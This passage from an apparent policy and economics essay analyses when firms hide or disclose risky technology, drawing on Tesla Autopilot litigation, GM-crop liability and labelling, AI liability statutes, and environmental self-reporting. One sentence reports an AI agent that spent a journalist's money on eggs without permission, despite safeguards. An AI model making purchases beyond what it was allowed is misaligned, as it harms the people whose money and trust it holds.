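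Tesla maintains that McGee alone was to blame. In its request for a new trial, it pointed out that he had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator in the seconds before the crash, according to Techyes' *Tesla wrongful death verdict court toss*. "Auto manufacturers do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers," its lawyers wrote. The federal reporting order didn't exist in 2019, but under its 30-second rule Autopilot would have counted as engaged. That rule determines only who must file a report. A jury still has to decide whether the person or the software caused the crash, and what happened in the last few seconds can matter a great deal to that decision.

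Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in a decision made public in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Carrier Management (2026). In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, as iFeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. The attorneys general argued that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation.

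Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). Leaving aside legal fees and the effect on other cases, refusing made sense only if Tesla thought it had less than about a one in four chance of losing as much as it did. Tesla may have overestimated how much the driver's admission would protect it.

### Makers that promise to pay

Some makers have offered to accept the liability that Tesla resisted. Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability for its cars in autonomous mode. The promise carried little risk at the time because customers couldn't yet buy such a car. Mercedes-Benz has made a similar promise for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that it first sold for slow motorway traffic. Other makers will soon face the same choice. Volkswagen has begun testing Level 3 in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims to deliver cars with it in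 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

Makers' promises to pay for crashes cover very different amounts of driving, so a maker that does not promise to pay is not necessarily less honest than one that does. Suppose a system drives 2,000 miles a year in slow traffic and causes one crash per million miles, at an average cost of $50,000. The promise costs the maker $100 per car each year, which it can add to the price. Suppose another system works almost everywhere, drives 10,000 miles a year and, without a person watching, would crash every 50,000 miles. The same promise would cost $10,000 per car each year. The second maker needs the driver's attention to prevent crashes, even if it has no concern about lawsuits.

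A carmaker's promise to accept liability works like a warranty. Grossman's argument about sellers who stay silent also applies to warranties, so buyers should assume that a maker who won't accept liability for its system knows the system isn't good enough. By this reasoning, buyers would have learned more from Tesla's refusal to accept liability than from the name "Full Self-Driving".

A maker that promises to pay only for crashes that happen "while the system drives" saves money whenever the system hands back control just before impact. Drivers would be much better protected if the promise also covered crashes soon after a handover, for example within the 30 seconds NHTSA uses in its crash-reporting rule. A driver would also need the car's log to prove when the handover happened, and the maker would normally have it.

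Level 2 will become harder to defend on technical grounds as the software improves. Tesla's own threshold is one to two million miles between driver interactions. If every interaction at that rate prevented a $50,000 crash, covering those crashes would cost between $250 and $500 a year for a car that drives itself 10,000 miles a year. A maker with a system that good that still insisted the driver was responsible for everything would be avoiding liability it could easily afford. Outsiders would have trouble spotting this, because makers of Level 2 systems don't have to report how often drivers take over.

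## Genetically modified crops

A laboratory can usually tell from a single leaf whether a maize plant is genetically modified (GM), whereas outsiders can rarely check what a car's software did. Most GM crops carry a gene inserted from another species, such as one that makes maize produce an insecticide. Legislatures have imposed liability and labelling rules on these crops because of how developers made them, without requiring proof that the crops harm anyone. Some genetic changes are much harder to detect than others, so GM crops allow a rough test of the model, in which the incentive to hide is strongest when detection is unlikely.

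### Liability for drifting pollen

Wind carries maize pollen into neighbouring fields. Under Germany's Genetic Engineering Act, as amended in 2004, a grower whose GM crop contaminates a neighbour's must compensate the neighbour. According to the Federal Constitutional Court (2010), which upheld the act, the neighbour can claim if she has to label her crop as GM, can no longer use a label such as "organic", or can't lawfully sell the crop. The grower owes the money even if he followed every rule of good practice. If several GM growers could be responsible and nobody can tell which one is, she can claim the whole sum from any of them.

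Suppose a neighbour harvests 200 tonnes of maize and has to sell it for €30 a tonne less because of the GM label, so she claims €6,000. If GM maize earns the grower an extra €50 per hectare on 20 hectares, he gains €1,000. A one in six chance of such a claim gives him an expected loss equal to that gain.

The neighbour in this example loses money only because her buyers dislike GM maize. If they stopped caring, the price would recover and most of the grower's liability would disappear. The model treats the liability gap and the disclosure penalty as separate costs, but here the disclosure penalty creates most of the liability gap.

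The state of Saxony-Anhalt, which challenged the act, called this a special liability for genetic engineering. The court disagreed, because German law already makes landowners pay for some nuisances without proof of fault, whatever they grow. But pollen from ordinary crops seldom forces anyone to change a label, so GM growers still face a risk that most farmers don't.

A grower can reduce the risk by planting at least 150 metres from conventional maize and 300 metres from organic maize, the distances the rules set. A neighbour can waive this protection in writing, and loses it if she doesn't answer the grower's enquiry within a month.

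### A public map of GM fields

BVL, Germany's food safety office, set up a public register of GM fields in February 2005. Growers must report each field at least three months before sowing, and face a fine if they report late, falsely or not at all. Anyone can go online and look up the crop, its modified traits, and the field's location and size. The office gives the grower's name and address only to people with a justified interest, but local residents often know who farms which field. A court has held that a business's wish to avoid a bad image doesn't make its GM planting a trade secret.

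Planting of GM maize grew after the register opened. Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German group critical of genetic engineering, reports 341 hectares in 2005 and 946 in 2006. Bärbel Höhn, a Green member of parliament, gave a figure of almost 3,000 for 2007. That was still only about 0.2% of Germany's maize, and the industry had aimed for 10,000 hectares.

Gen-ethisches Netzwerk reports that the register listed more than 2,000 hectares in early 2006 but only 953 by June. Protests or worried neighbours may have led some growers to withdraw fields. But growers had to register three months ahead, which also gave them a reason to list every field they might use and decide later, so the withdrawals are not a very good measure of how many planned plantings were abandoned. Most of the growers were large cooperatives and companies, which can more easily surround GM maize with their own land. This is the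 opposite of the shift to small, poorly funded firms that economists looked for in hazardous industries.

There is little sign that growers hid many fields. In 2007 seed companies had sold enough GM maize seed for only about 2,000 hectares, though Gen-ethisches Netzwerk thought the true area was larger. Widespread unregistered planting would have pushed seed sales well above the registered area. Registered growers also had a reason to report an unregistered neighbour, since they might otherwise have to pay for damage caused by the neighbour's pollen.

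Commercial planting ended because the German government banned MON810, the only commercially grown GM crop, in April 2009. In Lower Saxony, the area of GM trials and crops fell from 18 hectares in 2008 to 2 in 2009 and to zero by 2012, according to Gewerbeaufsicht Niedersachsen's *Genehmigte Freisetzungsfläche vs. Freisetzungs- und Anbaufläche* (2013). Deutscher Bundestag's *Monitoring von Genmais MON 810 verbessern* (2008) describes an earlier sales stop, which is a weaker explanation for the small area because it ended in December 2007, in time for the next season. Liability and the register may well have slowed planting before the ban, but the figures can't show by how much.

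### Destroyed fields

Saxony-Anhalt also argued that the register would help activists find fields to destroy. The court accepted that the register might make destruction more likely, but noted that activists had repeatedly attacked GM fields before it existed, and left the problem to the police.

The two sides' figures on destroyed fields seem to contradict each other. Bärbel Höhn's *Schlechte Erfahrungen mit dem Gentechnik Gesetz* reports that 15 fields were destroyed in 1999 and 19 in 2000, and that the number fell to fewer than five after the register opened. *Appell zur Förderung der Freilandforschung*, from the plant breeders' association BDP, reports that nearly half of field trials were destroyed in 2009 and attributes a halving of the number of planned trials and sites to such attacks.

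Both sides could be right. If activists destroyed 19 of 190 fields in one year and 4 of 8 in another, the number destroyed would fall by almost four fifths, but the risk to each field would rise fivefold. A grower deciding whether to plant cares about that risk. But neither side's figures isolate the register's effect. EU law already prevented governments from keeping the sites of experimental releases confidential, so activists could have found many of them without the register.

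Trials also declined in countries with other rules. Testbiotech (2024), another group critical of genetic engineering, reports that researchers in the EU applied for more than 250 trials of GM plants in some years of the 1990s and now apply for very few. A shrinking European market for GM crops is a more plausible cause of this decline than vandalism in Germany, which can't explain most of it. Food labels probably helped shrink the market.

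### How food makers responded to the EU label

The EU requires a label on food made from GM crops. Colin Carter and Guillaume Gruère reported in Choices (2003), an agricultural economics magazine, that labelled products were "virtually impossible" to find on shelves in the EU or Japan, which had a similar rule. The most likely reason is that food makers replaced their GM ingredients to avoid the label. Supermarkets may also have refused to stock labelled products.

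A small expected loss of customers is enough to make a manufacturer stop using GM ingredients. Suppose it earns 20 cents on each packet of biscuits, including one cent saved by using GM soy. If the label would drive away more than 5% of buyers, switching to other soy is more profitable. In the model's terms, B is so small that even a modest disclosure penalty leads to abandonment, without any liability gap. Carter and Gruère concluded that the label hadn't given shoppers a real choice, because no labelled products were on sale.

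European shoppers still ate a lot of food made using genetic engineering. A University of Freiburg training document explains that the labelling requirement doesn't cover milk from cows that ate GM feed or cheese made with rennet from GM microbes. A dairy can therefore keep using GM feed and legally sell its milk unlabelled.

*What labelling policy for consumer choice* (Gruère, Carter and Farzin, 2008) contrasts the EU's rule with Canada's voluntary label for food made *without* GM ingredients. In Canada, a maker that uses GM soy does not have to disclose it, while makers that avoid it have to advertise this themselves and pay to prove it.

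### "Bioengineered" food in the United States

Congress passed a national disclosure law in 2016, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) finished the detailed rule in 2018. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the rule gave makers four ways to disclose. Two of them, a QR code and a text-message service, required shoppers to look up the information themselves.

These options could cut the disclosure penalty to almost nothing. If the disclosure would put off 10% of the people who read it, but only 2% of shoppers scan the code, the maker loses about 0.2% of its sales. The required term, "bioengineered", was also unfamiliar, since most shoppers knew the terms "GMO" and "genetically modified".

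The rule's exemption for highly refined ingredients mattered more. Oil from GM soybeans and sugar from GM beets often contain no detectable DNA. *Ninth Circuit Upends USDA's Bioengineered Food Disclosure Requirements* explains that USDA excluded food from its definition of bioengineered food if refining had made the modified genetic material undetectable. A food maker could therefore use such ingredients without disclosing that they came from GM crops and still comply with the rule.

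Natural Grocers, a supermarket chain, and several advocacy groups sued. In October 2025 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, gave them part of what they wanted:

- The term "bioengineered" stays, according to Law360's *Natural Grocers, et al v. Brooke Rollins, et al*.
- The exemption for refined food rested on a legal error. Hogan Lovells' *Appellate court invalidates key elements of bioengineered food disclosure standard regulations* adds that the judges hinted USDA might reach a similar result under another part of the statute.
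- The QR-code and text-message provisions were unlawful, because USDA itself had found in 2017 that shoppers had trouble using such codes in stores. A lower court had agreed but left the provisions in force. Covington's *Ninth Circuit Invalidates USDA's Exemption for Highly Refined Foods* (2025) reports that the appeals court told it to strike them down for the future.

Makers that relied on these provisions weren't concealing anything, because the regulator had written them into the rule. Provisions like these can weaken a disclosure duty as effectively as evasion by firms.

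### Vermont's labels and the disclosure penalty

Vermont briefly required its own labels in 2016, before the national law overrode them. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) analysed more than 7,800 survey responses from 2014 to 2017, using the same difference-in-differences method as the Kickstarter study. It found that labelling reduced opposition to GM food in Vermont by 19%. Opposition kept rising nationally, according to Alliance for Science's *Labeling decreases opposition toward GMOs, study finds* (2018).

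Opposition did not rise, as it should have if a label always worked as a warning. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels give people a sense of control, which makes a risk seem smaller. Another possible explanation is that shoppers stop finding the words alarming after seeing them on dozens of ordinary products.

The estimate has two weaknesses. According to Purdue University's *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food* (2018), the Vermont survey asked how strongly people supported or opposed GM food, while the national survey asked how concerned they were about it. Both used a five-point scale, but support and concern can change independently. Vermont was also the only state with such labels, so anything else that changed opinion there at the time would look like an effect of the law.

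Even if the estimate is right, it measures opinion of a technology, whereas a food maker cares about sales of one product. A shopper may worry less about GM food and still pick the unlabelled packet when it costs the same. The study is therefore good evidence that the disclosure penalty can change over time, but weaker evidence that a single firm can safely disclose while its rivals stay silent. This may be why Vermont's experience differed from Europe's. In Vermont, labels appeared on many products at once, whereas in Europe a maker that kept its GM ingredients would have been almost the only one with a label.

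### What a laboratory can find

Refining can remove the evidence of an inserted gene. Newer gene-editing methods can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA without adding anything from another species. If the same change could arise by natural mutation, no test of the plant can show that someone edited it.

| What the food contains | Can a laboratory test find it? | EU rule | US rule |
|---|---|---|---|
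| An inserted gene, in whole or lightly processed food | Usually | Label | Disclosure |
| Oil, sugar or starch refined from such a crop | Often not | Label, enforced through records | Exempt under the 2018 rule, until the court rejected the exemption |
| An edit that could have occurred naturally | No | GM rules until July 2028, then mostly exempt | Outside the definition |

The EU extended its GM label to highly refined oils, sugars and starches in 2003, according to the Cato Institute. Inspectors enforce it through documents that each seller passes to the next buyer. A mill that buys 1,000 tonnes of non-GM soybeans can press about 200 tonnes of oil from them. If it sells 300 tonnes as non-GM oil, inspectors can find the excess in its records, even though they can't find it by testing the oil. The probability of detection therefore isn't necessarily low when laboratory tests work poorly.

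Gene editing is harder to handle this way, because the breeder may be the only one who knows how the plant was produced. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that edited plants fall under the GM rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) changes this, and acknowledges that the old rules are hard to enforce where tests can't distinguish an edited plant from a conventionally bred one. It applies from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission.

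Under the new regulation, a plant whose edits could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding can get "category 1" status, which exempts it from the GM rules, including food labelling. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide don't qualify. Breeders must still register category 1 plants in a public database and mark the seed "NGT-1", and organic farmers may not use them. None of these rules applies to an identical plant from conventional breeding, so the law firm Osborne Clarke is only partly right to describe the regulation as a move to regulating plants by their final genetic make-up instead of how breeders made them.

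A breeder could therefore gain by claiming that an edited plant came from ordinary crossing. But Europe doesn't grant patents for plants produced only by crossing and selection, so a breeder that wants to patent its edit has to reveal that it made one. If it doesn't want a patent, little discourages the false claim except the risk that its own staff or laboratory records will reveal the edit.

Liability may also remain where labelling is no longer required. According to a legal opinion for VLOG (2026), the German association for GM-free food, the EU regulation doesn't fully settle neighbours' claims under national law. If German courts agree, an organic farmer might still sue over pollen from a category 1 plant, though proving where an undetectable genetic change came from would be difficult.

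These rules fit the model only loosely. GM ingredients largely disappeared from labelled European food where tests could find them, as the model predicts when detection is likely and the gain is small. But legislatures often relaxed the labelling duty where tests could not detect GM ingredients, so there are few cases in which only detectability changed. The best test would be gene-edited crops in the EU between 2018 and 2028, when the full duty applies but no laboratory test can detect violations. That would make violations tempting, but it also means nobody can count them.

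### Seeds and software

Text that AI has lightly polished poses much the same problem as a gene-edited plant, since a person could have written the same words. For AI, however, lawmakers have kept the duty and tried to create a trace by requiring developers to mark what their systems produce. No EU rule requires breeders to insert a detectable marker into an edited plant.

The comparison is weaker for records. A farmer who wants GM maize has to buy seed each year from one of a few companies, plant it outdoors and sell a harvest that someone can weigh, so seed sellers, neighbours and buyers hold evidence that he doesn't control. An employer's AI use leaves mainly internal records, and nothing like the mill's books limits how much it can use the software. The employer could score 200 applications or 200,000 under the same licence. The vendor may know how many, but an applicant doesn't, and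 an employer that runs the model on its own computers may have the only count.

Firms also have more to lose by giving up AI than food makers had by giving up GM ingredients. Replacing GM soy cost a biscuit maker perhaps a cent a packet, so it had little reason to cheat. An employer that gives up its scoring software has to pay people to read 2,000 applications. The European label mostly drove GM ingredients out of food, but a similar rule for AI would probably lead fewer firms to give up the technology and more to hide that they use it.

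## Rules that make disclosure the cheaper choice

A legislature can change what a firm gains by hiding AI use, even though it can't make software as traceable as a bag of seed. In the model, an employer hides its AI use when (1 − q)(W + M) > c + qF. A rule can reduce the liability gap W, raise the sanction F for concealment, raise the detection probability q, or make relabelling fail more often. Legislatures have little control over the disclosure penalty M, which depends on applicants and customers. With the starting values (B = 100, W = 60, M = 20 and c = 5, in thousands of dollars, and q = 0.1), the employer earns 20 by disclosing and 87 − 0.1F by hiding.

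### Equal liability with or without AI

Technology-neutral liability sets W to zero. Two American statutes partly achieve this by forbidding firms to blame the AI. The *Generative Artificial Intelligence* chapter of the Utah Code (2025) bars a firm that breaks consumer protection law from arguing in its defense that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. In any lawsuit over harm from AI, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used the system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm".

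Both statutes close a negative gap, where using AI would lower expected liability. Suppose an employer expects to owe 80 for biased rejections by its recruiters, and courts would accept "the AI did it" as an excuse a quarter of the time. Letting software decide would save the employer 20, so W would be −20. Barring the excuse brings W back to zero.

But barring the excuse does not reduce a positive gap. An employer whose W was 60 because of an insurance exclusion and an AI-only duty still has a W of 60 after AB 316. A legislature that wants equal liability also has to repeal the AI-only duties or extend them to human decisions, and it may have to deal with insurers separately.

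The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316 narrow but targeted. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. An employer might argue that nobody could have foreseen that its software would mark down applicants from one town, and a court might find this easier to believe about software than about a recruiter. Using AI could therefore still slightly reduce the employer's liability.

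Even when W is zero, F must exceed 130 before the employer discloses, because it still wants to avoid losing applicants. Utah therefore adds a disclosure duty. A business must disclose its use of generative AI if a customer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations must disclose it unasked when the interaction is high-risk, such as when the AI gives personalised medical or legal advice. The fine is up to $2,500 per violation, so 52 violations would add up to 130. If each undisclosed conversation counts separately, a busy chatbot could exceed 52 violations in a day.

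Utah has narrowed the disclosure duties in its original 2024 act (Gluck, 2025, *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*). The law also applies only to systems that work "with limited or no human oversight", so a firm could have an employee watch the chats and claim that the law doesn't apply. Neutral liability makes this less tempting. When W is zero, a nominal reviewer who costs 15 can save the employer at most 20.

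### Lyons's objection and the replies to it

Fairness between people and machines is only one of Lyons's reasons for preferring Utah's approach to AI-specific liability. Firms can test, audit and correct software in ways they can't with a recruiter, so a rule that discourages AI in hiring or lending may preserve worse human decisions. Start-ups and charities also can't pay for the testing and lawyers that large companies can. Under Colorado's 2024 act, since replaced, a firm that did all the required work would have earned only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care.

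The article offers no data, and it predicts less adoption of AI but doesn't argue that firms will conceal their use. In the model's terms, Lyons compares disclosing AI use with giving it up and leaves out hiding it. If firms can also hide it, AI use should fall by less than Lyons expects, because some firms will carry on in secret, but those will be the less honest ones. An employer that gains 70 from its software would lose 10 by disclosing, so an honest one gives the software up. A dishonest competitor with the same software earns 57 by hiding it, if there is no sanction for concealment. This seems to me a worse result than the loss of adoption alone, because the dishonest employer uses the software on applicants without notifying them.

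The best argument for AI-specific liability is that equal rules don't produce equal liability when one kind of harm is harder to prove. Suppose a biased recruiter and a biased program would each cause an applicant $100,000 of harm. She has a 20% chance of proving the recruiter's bias, because colleagues heard his remarks, and a 5% chance of proving the program's. The employer expects to pay $20,000 if it uses the recruiter and $5,000 if it uses the program. A special rule that raised her chance of proving the program's bias to 20% would eliminate this liability gap, even though it would look like discrimination against AI.

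AI can also cause harm when nobody was careless. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes an OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built in safeguards against unauthorized purchases. A negligence rule may leave the victim of a larger mistake with nothing. She would receive compensation under strict liability or from a no-fault fund, both of which Haykel discusses. But strict liability for AI alone creates a positive gap wherever a human who took reasonable care but made the same mistake would owe nothing.

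Finally, deployers know much more than their victims about what the software did. This is a good reason to make firms produce their records, or to presume a defect when they don't. Such a rule can apply to every product, as it does in the EU. This gap in knowledge is a weaker reason to make a firm pay more after the facts are known.

AI-only rules are therefore easiest to defend when they make up for missing evidence, and harder when they add a penalty that a firm would avoid by having a person do the same task equally badly.

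### Extra liability only for hidden use

A legislature could keep the extra liability of 60 but charge it only to firms that should have disclosed their AI use and didn't, leaving disclosed use under the ordinary law. The employer would then earn 80 by disclosing and, as before, 87 minus a tenth of the fine F by hiding. The fine needed to deter hiding falls to 70, compared with 130 under neutral liability and 670 when the extra liability applies to all AI use. Relabelling earns 61, so it is no longer attractive either.

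The fine may not be needed if liability takes the form of damages. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of serious harm, lawyers discovered the hidden AI in 55% of harmful cases. Hiding then earns 60 before any fine, compared with 80 from disclosing.

The obvious way round this rule is to put a notice on everything. Utah already has a mild version of this, a safe harbour that protects a firm from enforcement of the disclosure duty if its AI clearly identifies itself at the start of a conversation and throughout. Many firms will presumably label every chatbot, since that is easier than working out which conversations are high-risk. This does little harm because the label is true and the customer sees it at the right moment.

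Blanket notices would be less useful in hiring. An employer could write "We may use automated tools" whether its software sorts files by date or rejects 1,950 people. Employers would have to state in the notice the step where they used AI and roughly how many applicants the software removed. Otherwise they would get the protection without disclosing much.

Disclosure also mustn't excuse carelessness. Utah's safe harbour covers only the disclosure duty, so a firm is still liable if its well-labelled chatbot deceives a customer. The "carrot" in Haykel's title is a broader immunity from liability, offered in exchange for measures such as outside audits and transparency. If a notice alone gave immunity, an employer would have no reason to spend $20,000 on a test that prevents $50,000 of harm to applicants.

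Firms that misread the definition would suffer most from this design, because they would owe the same 60 as a firm that hid its software on purpose. A grace period for correcting honest mistakes would help them, though a firm that was hiding its software could use it too.

### The theory of self-reporting

None of these rules gives a firm that has already hidden its AI use a reason to disclose it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, work out how much a penalty must be reduced to get violators to report themselves.

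Suppose 300 of a region's 1,000 factories illegally dump waste. Inspectors visit 10% of factories, and the fine is $100,000, so a factory that dumps expects to pay $10,000. The regulator now offers a fixed fine of just under $10,000 to any factory that confesses. All 300 confess. Dumping costs almost the same as before, so no additional factories choose to dump. But inspectors now need to visit only 10% of the 700 that didn't confess, which saves 30 visits.

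In general, the reduced fine should equal the full fine multiplied by the probability of detection. A firm with a 10% chance of being caught would get a 90% discount, and a firm with a 90% chance would get a 10% discount. The reduction should therefore be large for a firm that confesses before anyone suspects it, and very small for one that confesses after investigators have found most of the evidence.

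The regulator also has more paperwork, because it collects 300 fines with the offer instead of 30. If an inspection costs $9,000, the scheme saves money only when processing a fine costs less than $1,000.

*Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (Innes, 2001) adds that firms that confess stop spending money to avoid detection. This spending is the cost c in the model, and it is pure waste. *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension* (Innes, 2000) finds that when the chance of getting caught varies between violators, the best scheme draws confessions only from those most likely to be caught.

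Waiving the fine may not be enough to make an employer disclose hidden AI. Suppose the fine, F, is 300. If someone discovers the software, the employer bears 60 in liability, 20 in lost applicants and the fine, or 380 in total. At a detection probability of 0.1, its expected cost is 38. Even if the state waives the whole fine, the employer won't confess, because confessing would cost it 80 with certainty. The waiver works only if F is above 720, when the expected cost of hiding the software exceeds 80.

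The state could also waive the extra liability. Confessing would then cost 20, so the employer would confess. But if the liability takes the form of damages, the waiver takes money from the applicants to reward the employer that hid its AI use from them. The state could also keep the confession secret, which would remove M. But if confessing cost nothing, employers could hide their AI use until discovery looked likely and then confess.

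Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why people don't report themselves in practice. The reduction in penalty may be too small, they may underestimate the risk or not know they broke a rule, or they may know that they in particular are unlikely to be caught. All three probably apply to AI. For example, an employer that thinks its scoring software is just a filter may not know it broke a rule.

### Environmental violations that firms report themselves

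The best evidence on self-reporting comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 1995 Audit Policy. EPA divides a fine into the money a firm saved by breaking the rule and a punitive part, which it calls "gravity". A firm that finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and fixes it within 60 days can avoid the whole punitive part. A firm that finds the violation some other way can avoid 75% of it. The firm must report before it learns of an inspection, and EPA excludes violations that caused serious harm.

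Firms use the policy. According to EPA's *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026), the agency received 538 disclosures or agreements with new owners in fiscal 2025, covering 957 facilities. It concluded 2,127 civil enforcement cases that year.

Firms' self-reports are less impressive. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 self-reported violations from 1994 to 1999 with roughly 20,000 that the agency found in its ordinary work.

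| | Self-reported | Found by the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Emissions and other violations | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 in administrative cases |

One telephone company, GTE, accounted for hundreds of the violations, because it hadn't notified local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

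The discount waives only the punitive part of the fine, which explains part of this pattern. A firm that confesses still pays back what it saved, so it gains by confessing only if the punitive share of the fine is larger than the chance of going undetected. If that chance is 90%, the punitive part must exceed 90% of the fine. GTE had saved only $52,264 by not filing its notices and escaped a punitive fine of $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. A factory that saved millions by not buying a filter would get a much smaller share of its fine waived. Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest that firms may confess to small violations as a "red herring" to distract inspectors from large ones, and that some stay silent because a confession could help private citizens sue.

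I expect employers would do the same. They would report that they posted a notice three weeks late but keep quiet about a model that rejects older applicants.

Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, tested whether disclosing a violation leads to fewer inspections, using records on about 631,000 facilities that handle hazardous waste. A typical facility had a 1.87% chance of being inspected in 2002, but only a 0.04% chance if it had disclosed a violation in 2001. For facilities with a record of violations, the chance was 15.33% without a disclosure and 0.08% with one. Such a drop would give a firm good reason to disclose a minor violation to divert inspectors from a serious one, although Stafford couldn't observe whether any firm was doing this.

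Even so, the typical facility had only a 0.02% chance of disclosing anything in a year. State laws that gave immunity to firms that reported themselves doubled this to about 0.04%. Laws that only kept a firm's audit documents out of court had no significant effect.

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied air pollution instead. Facilities that had committed to police themselves later had fewer accidental toxic releases, and inspectors visited them less often. But both results held only for facilities with clean records. This conflicts with Stafford's result for facilities with bad records, perhaps because the studies covered different pollution programmes. If Toffel and Short are right, inspectors are less easily distracted than the red herring theory assumes.

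Researchers also disagree about whether the threat of inspection leads companies to disclose violations. Stafford found that facilities with more past inspections disclosed more often. *Corporate self policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that had disclosed violations with 551 that the government had caught, and found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure. But that comparison could easily miss an effect. The government usually catches companies by inspecting them, so the companies it caught had probably faced many inspections too.

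*Coming Forward*, a study of company accounts, is harder to reconcile with the model. It followed more than 2,500 public companies for eight years, 170 of which voluntarily corrected their past earnings. Companies were more likely to do so under informal pressure from others in their industry, and less likely in response to formal sanctions. The model accounts for what other firms do only in that M shrinks when everyone discloses.

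### Pilots and hospitals

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which doesn't punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the aviation regulator hears about the violation from someone else. NASA also removes names before sharing the reports. Crimes and accidents don't qualify for these protections. Pilots and others have sent in more than a million reports, but nobody knows how many they would have sent without the immunity.

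A reporting system for AI would let an employer report a biased model to a body that doesn't fine anyone. The reports would help people learn how hiring software fails, but they would do less for the rejected applicants, who would not find out that the model was biased.

In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors to the patients they had harmed and offering compensation. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared the years before and after the change. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no control group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan in the later years, so the programme may account for only part of the drop. Still, disclosure evidently didn't cause a surge in lawsuits. If it calms people who would otherwise sue, managers may be overestimating W.

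### Making discovery more likely

Raising the detection probability makes every penalty more effective. With W back at 60, doubling q from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the fine needed to induce disclosure from 670 to 295.

Employees are the cheapest way to detect concealed AI use because they already know about it. If five recruiters know about the software and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. With twenty recruiters, it is about 64%. Protection from dismissal should make each employee more likely to report, and rewards should increase that likelihood further. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Most AI hiring penalties are too small to support rewards on that scale. A fifth of the largest yearly fine possible under New York City's law would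 be about $110,000, which might tempt a recruiter to report, but the city has shown little interest in collecting such fines.

An employer can respond by letting fewer people know about its hiring software. It might have one manager run the software and give the recruiters a list. It might also stop testing for bias because, as Pfaff and Sanchirico note, an internal audit creates documents that a court can demand and witnesses that a lawyer can question.

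Vendors' records would be harder to avoid. If a state required sellers of hiring software to file their customer lists, and those sellers supplied 80% of the employers that use it, q would be at least 0.8 for the average user. A fine of 14 would then be enough. To stay off the lists, employers would have to build their own tools or use a recruitment agency, which costs more than deleting emails. This seems to me the most promising way to raise q. Honest vendors would object to publishing their customers' names, but a confidential filing would work just as well.

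### Comparing what firms tell different audiences

Regulators and investors can also check a firm's statements against each other. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) warns companies that documents they file under AI laws may become evidence in shareholder lawsuits. From January 2027, New York will require developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Lawyers can compare each dated report with what the company told the public that week.

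In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. The full story came out after California suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued in *Shamoon v. GM*, and in March 2025 a judge let key claims proceed, partly because Cruise's public account differed from the regulatory record. The ruling allows investors to try to prove deception but doesn't establish that any occurred.

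The judge also found the description of the cars as "fully driverless" too loose to be false, since investors would take it to mean only that nobody sat in the driver's seat. But the investors could challenge "Level 4" because that term has a technical definition.

In the model, liability for a mismatch raises F, because a false filing can lead to a shareholder lawsuit as well as a fine. It also raises q, because it gives lawyers a financial reason to read both documents. Such lawsuits are still uncommon. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, 7% more than in 2024.

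This threat works best on a company that boasts about AI to investors and denies using it to a regulator. A private company has no shareholders who could sue over a fall in the share price, and an employer that tells nobody about its software has made no statements that could contradict each other. Companies can also make their statements vaguer, though readers will then learn less from them. Pao and colleagues give companies the sensible legal advice to use plain, non-technical language in public, because it is harder to check against a definition.

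### A definition with few exemptions

Legislatures can make relabelling fail more often by covering any AI use that has more than a trivial influence on a decision, as Colorado does with some exceptions. In the model, relabelling earns 85 minus 80 times the chance that it fails. A wider definition might raise that chance from 30% to 60%, which would reduce what relabelling earns from 61 to 37.

The employer won't necessarily disclose under the wider definition. If F is 300, hiding earns 57, so the employer switches from relabelling, a legal position it argued openly, to hiding its AI use. If W is zero, relabelling saves the employer much less, so the definition has to catch only 25% of nominal reviewers to make disclosure more profitable than relabelling, compared with 81% when W is 60.

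A broad definition that carries heavy liability also makes firms give up AI. Disclosure is unprofitable for any employer that gains less than 80 from its software. Lyons worries about this loss because some of that software may treat applicants more fairly than the recruiters who would replace it.

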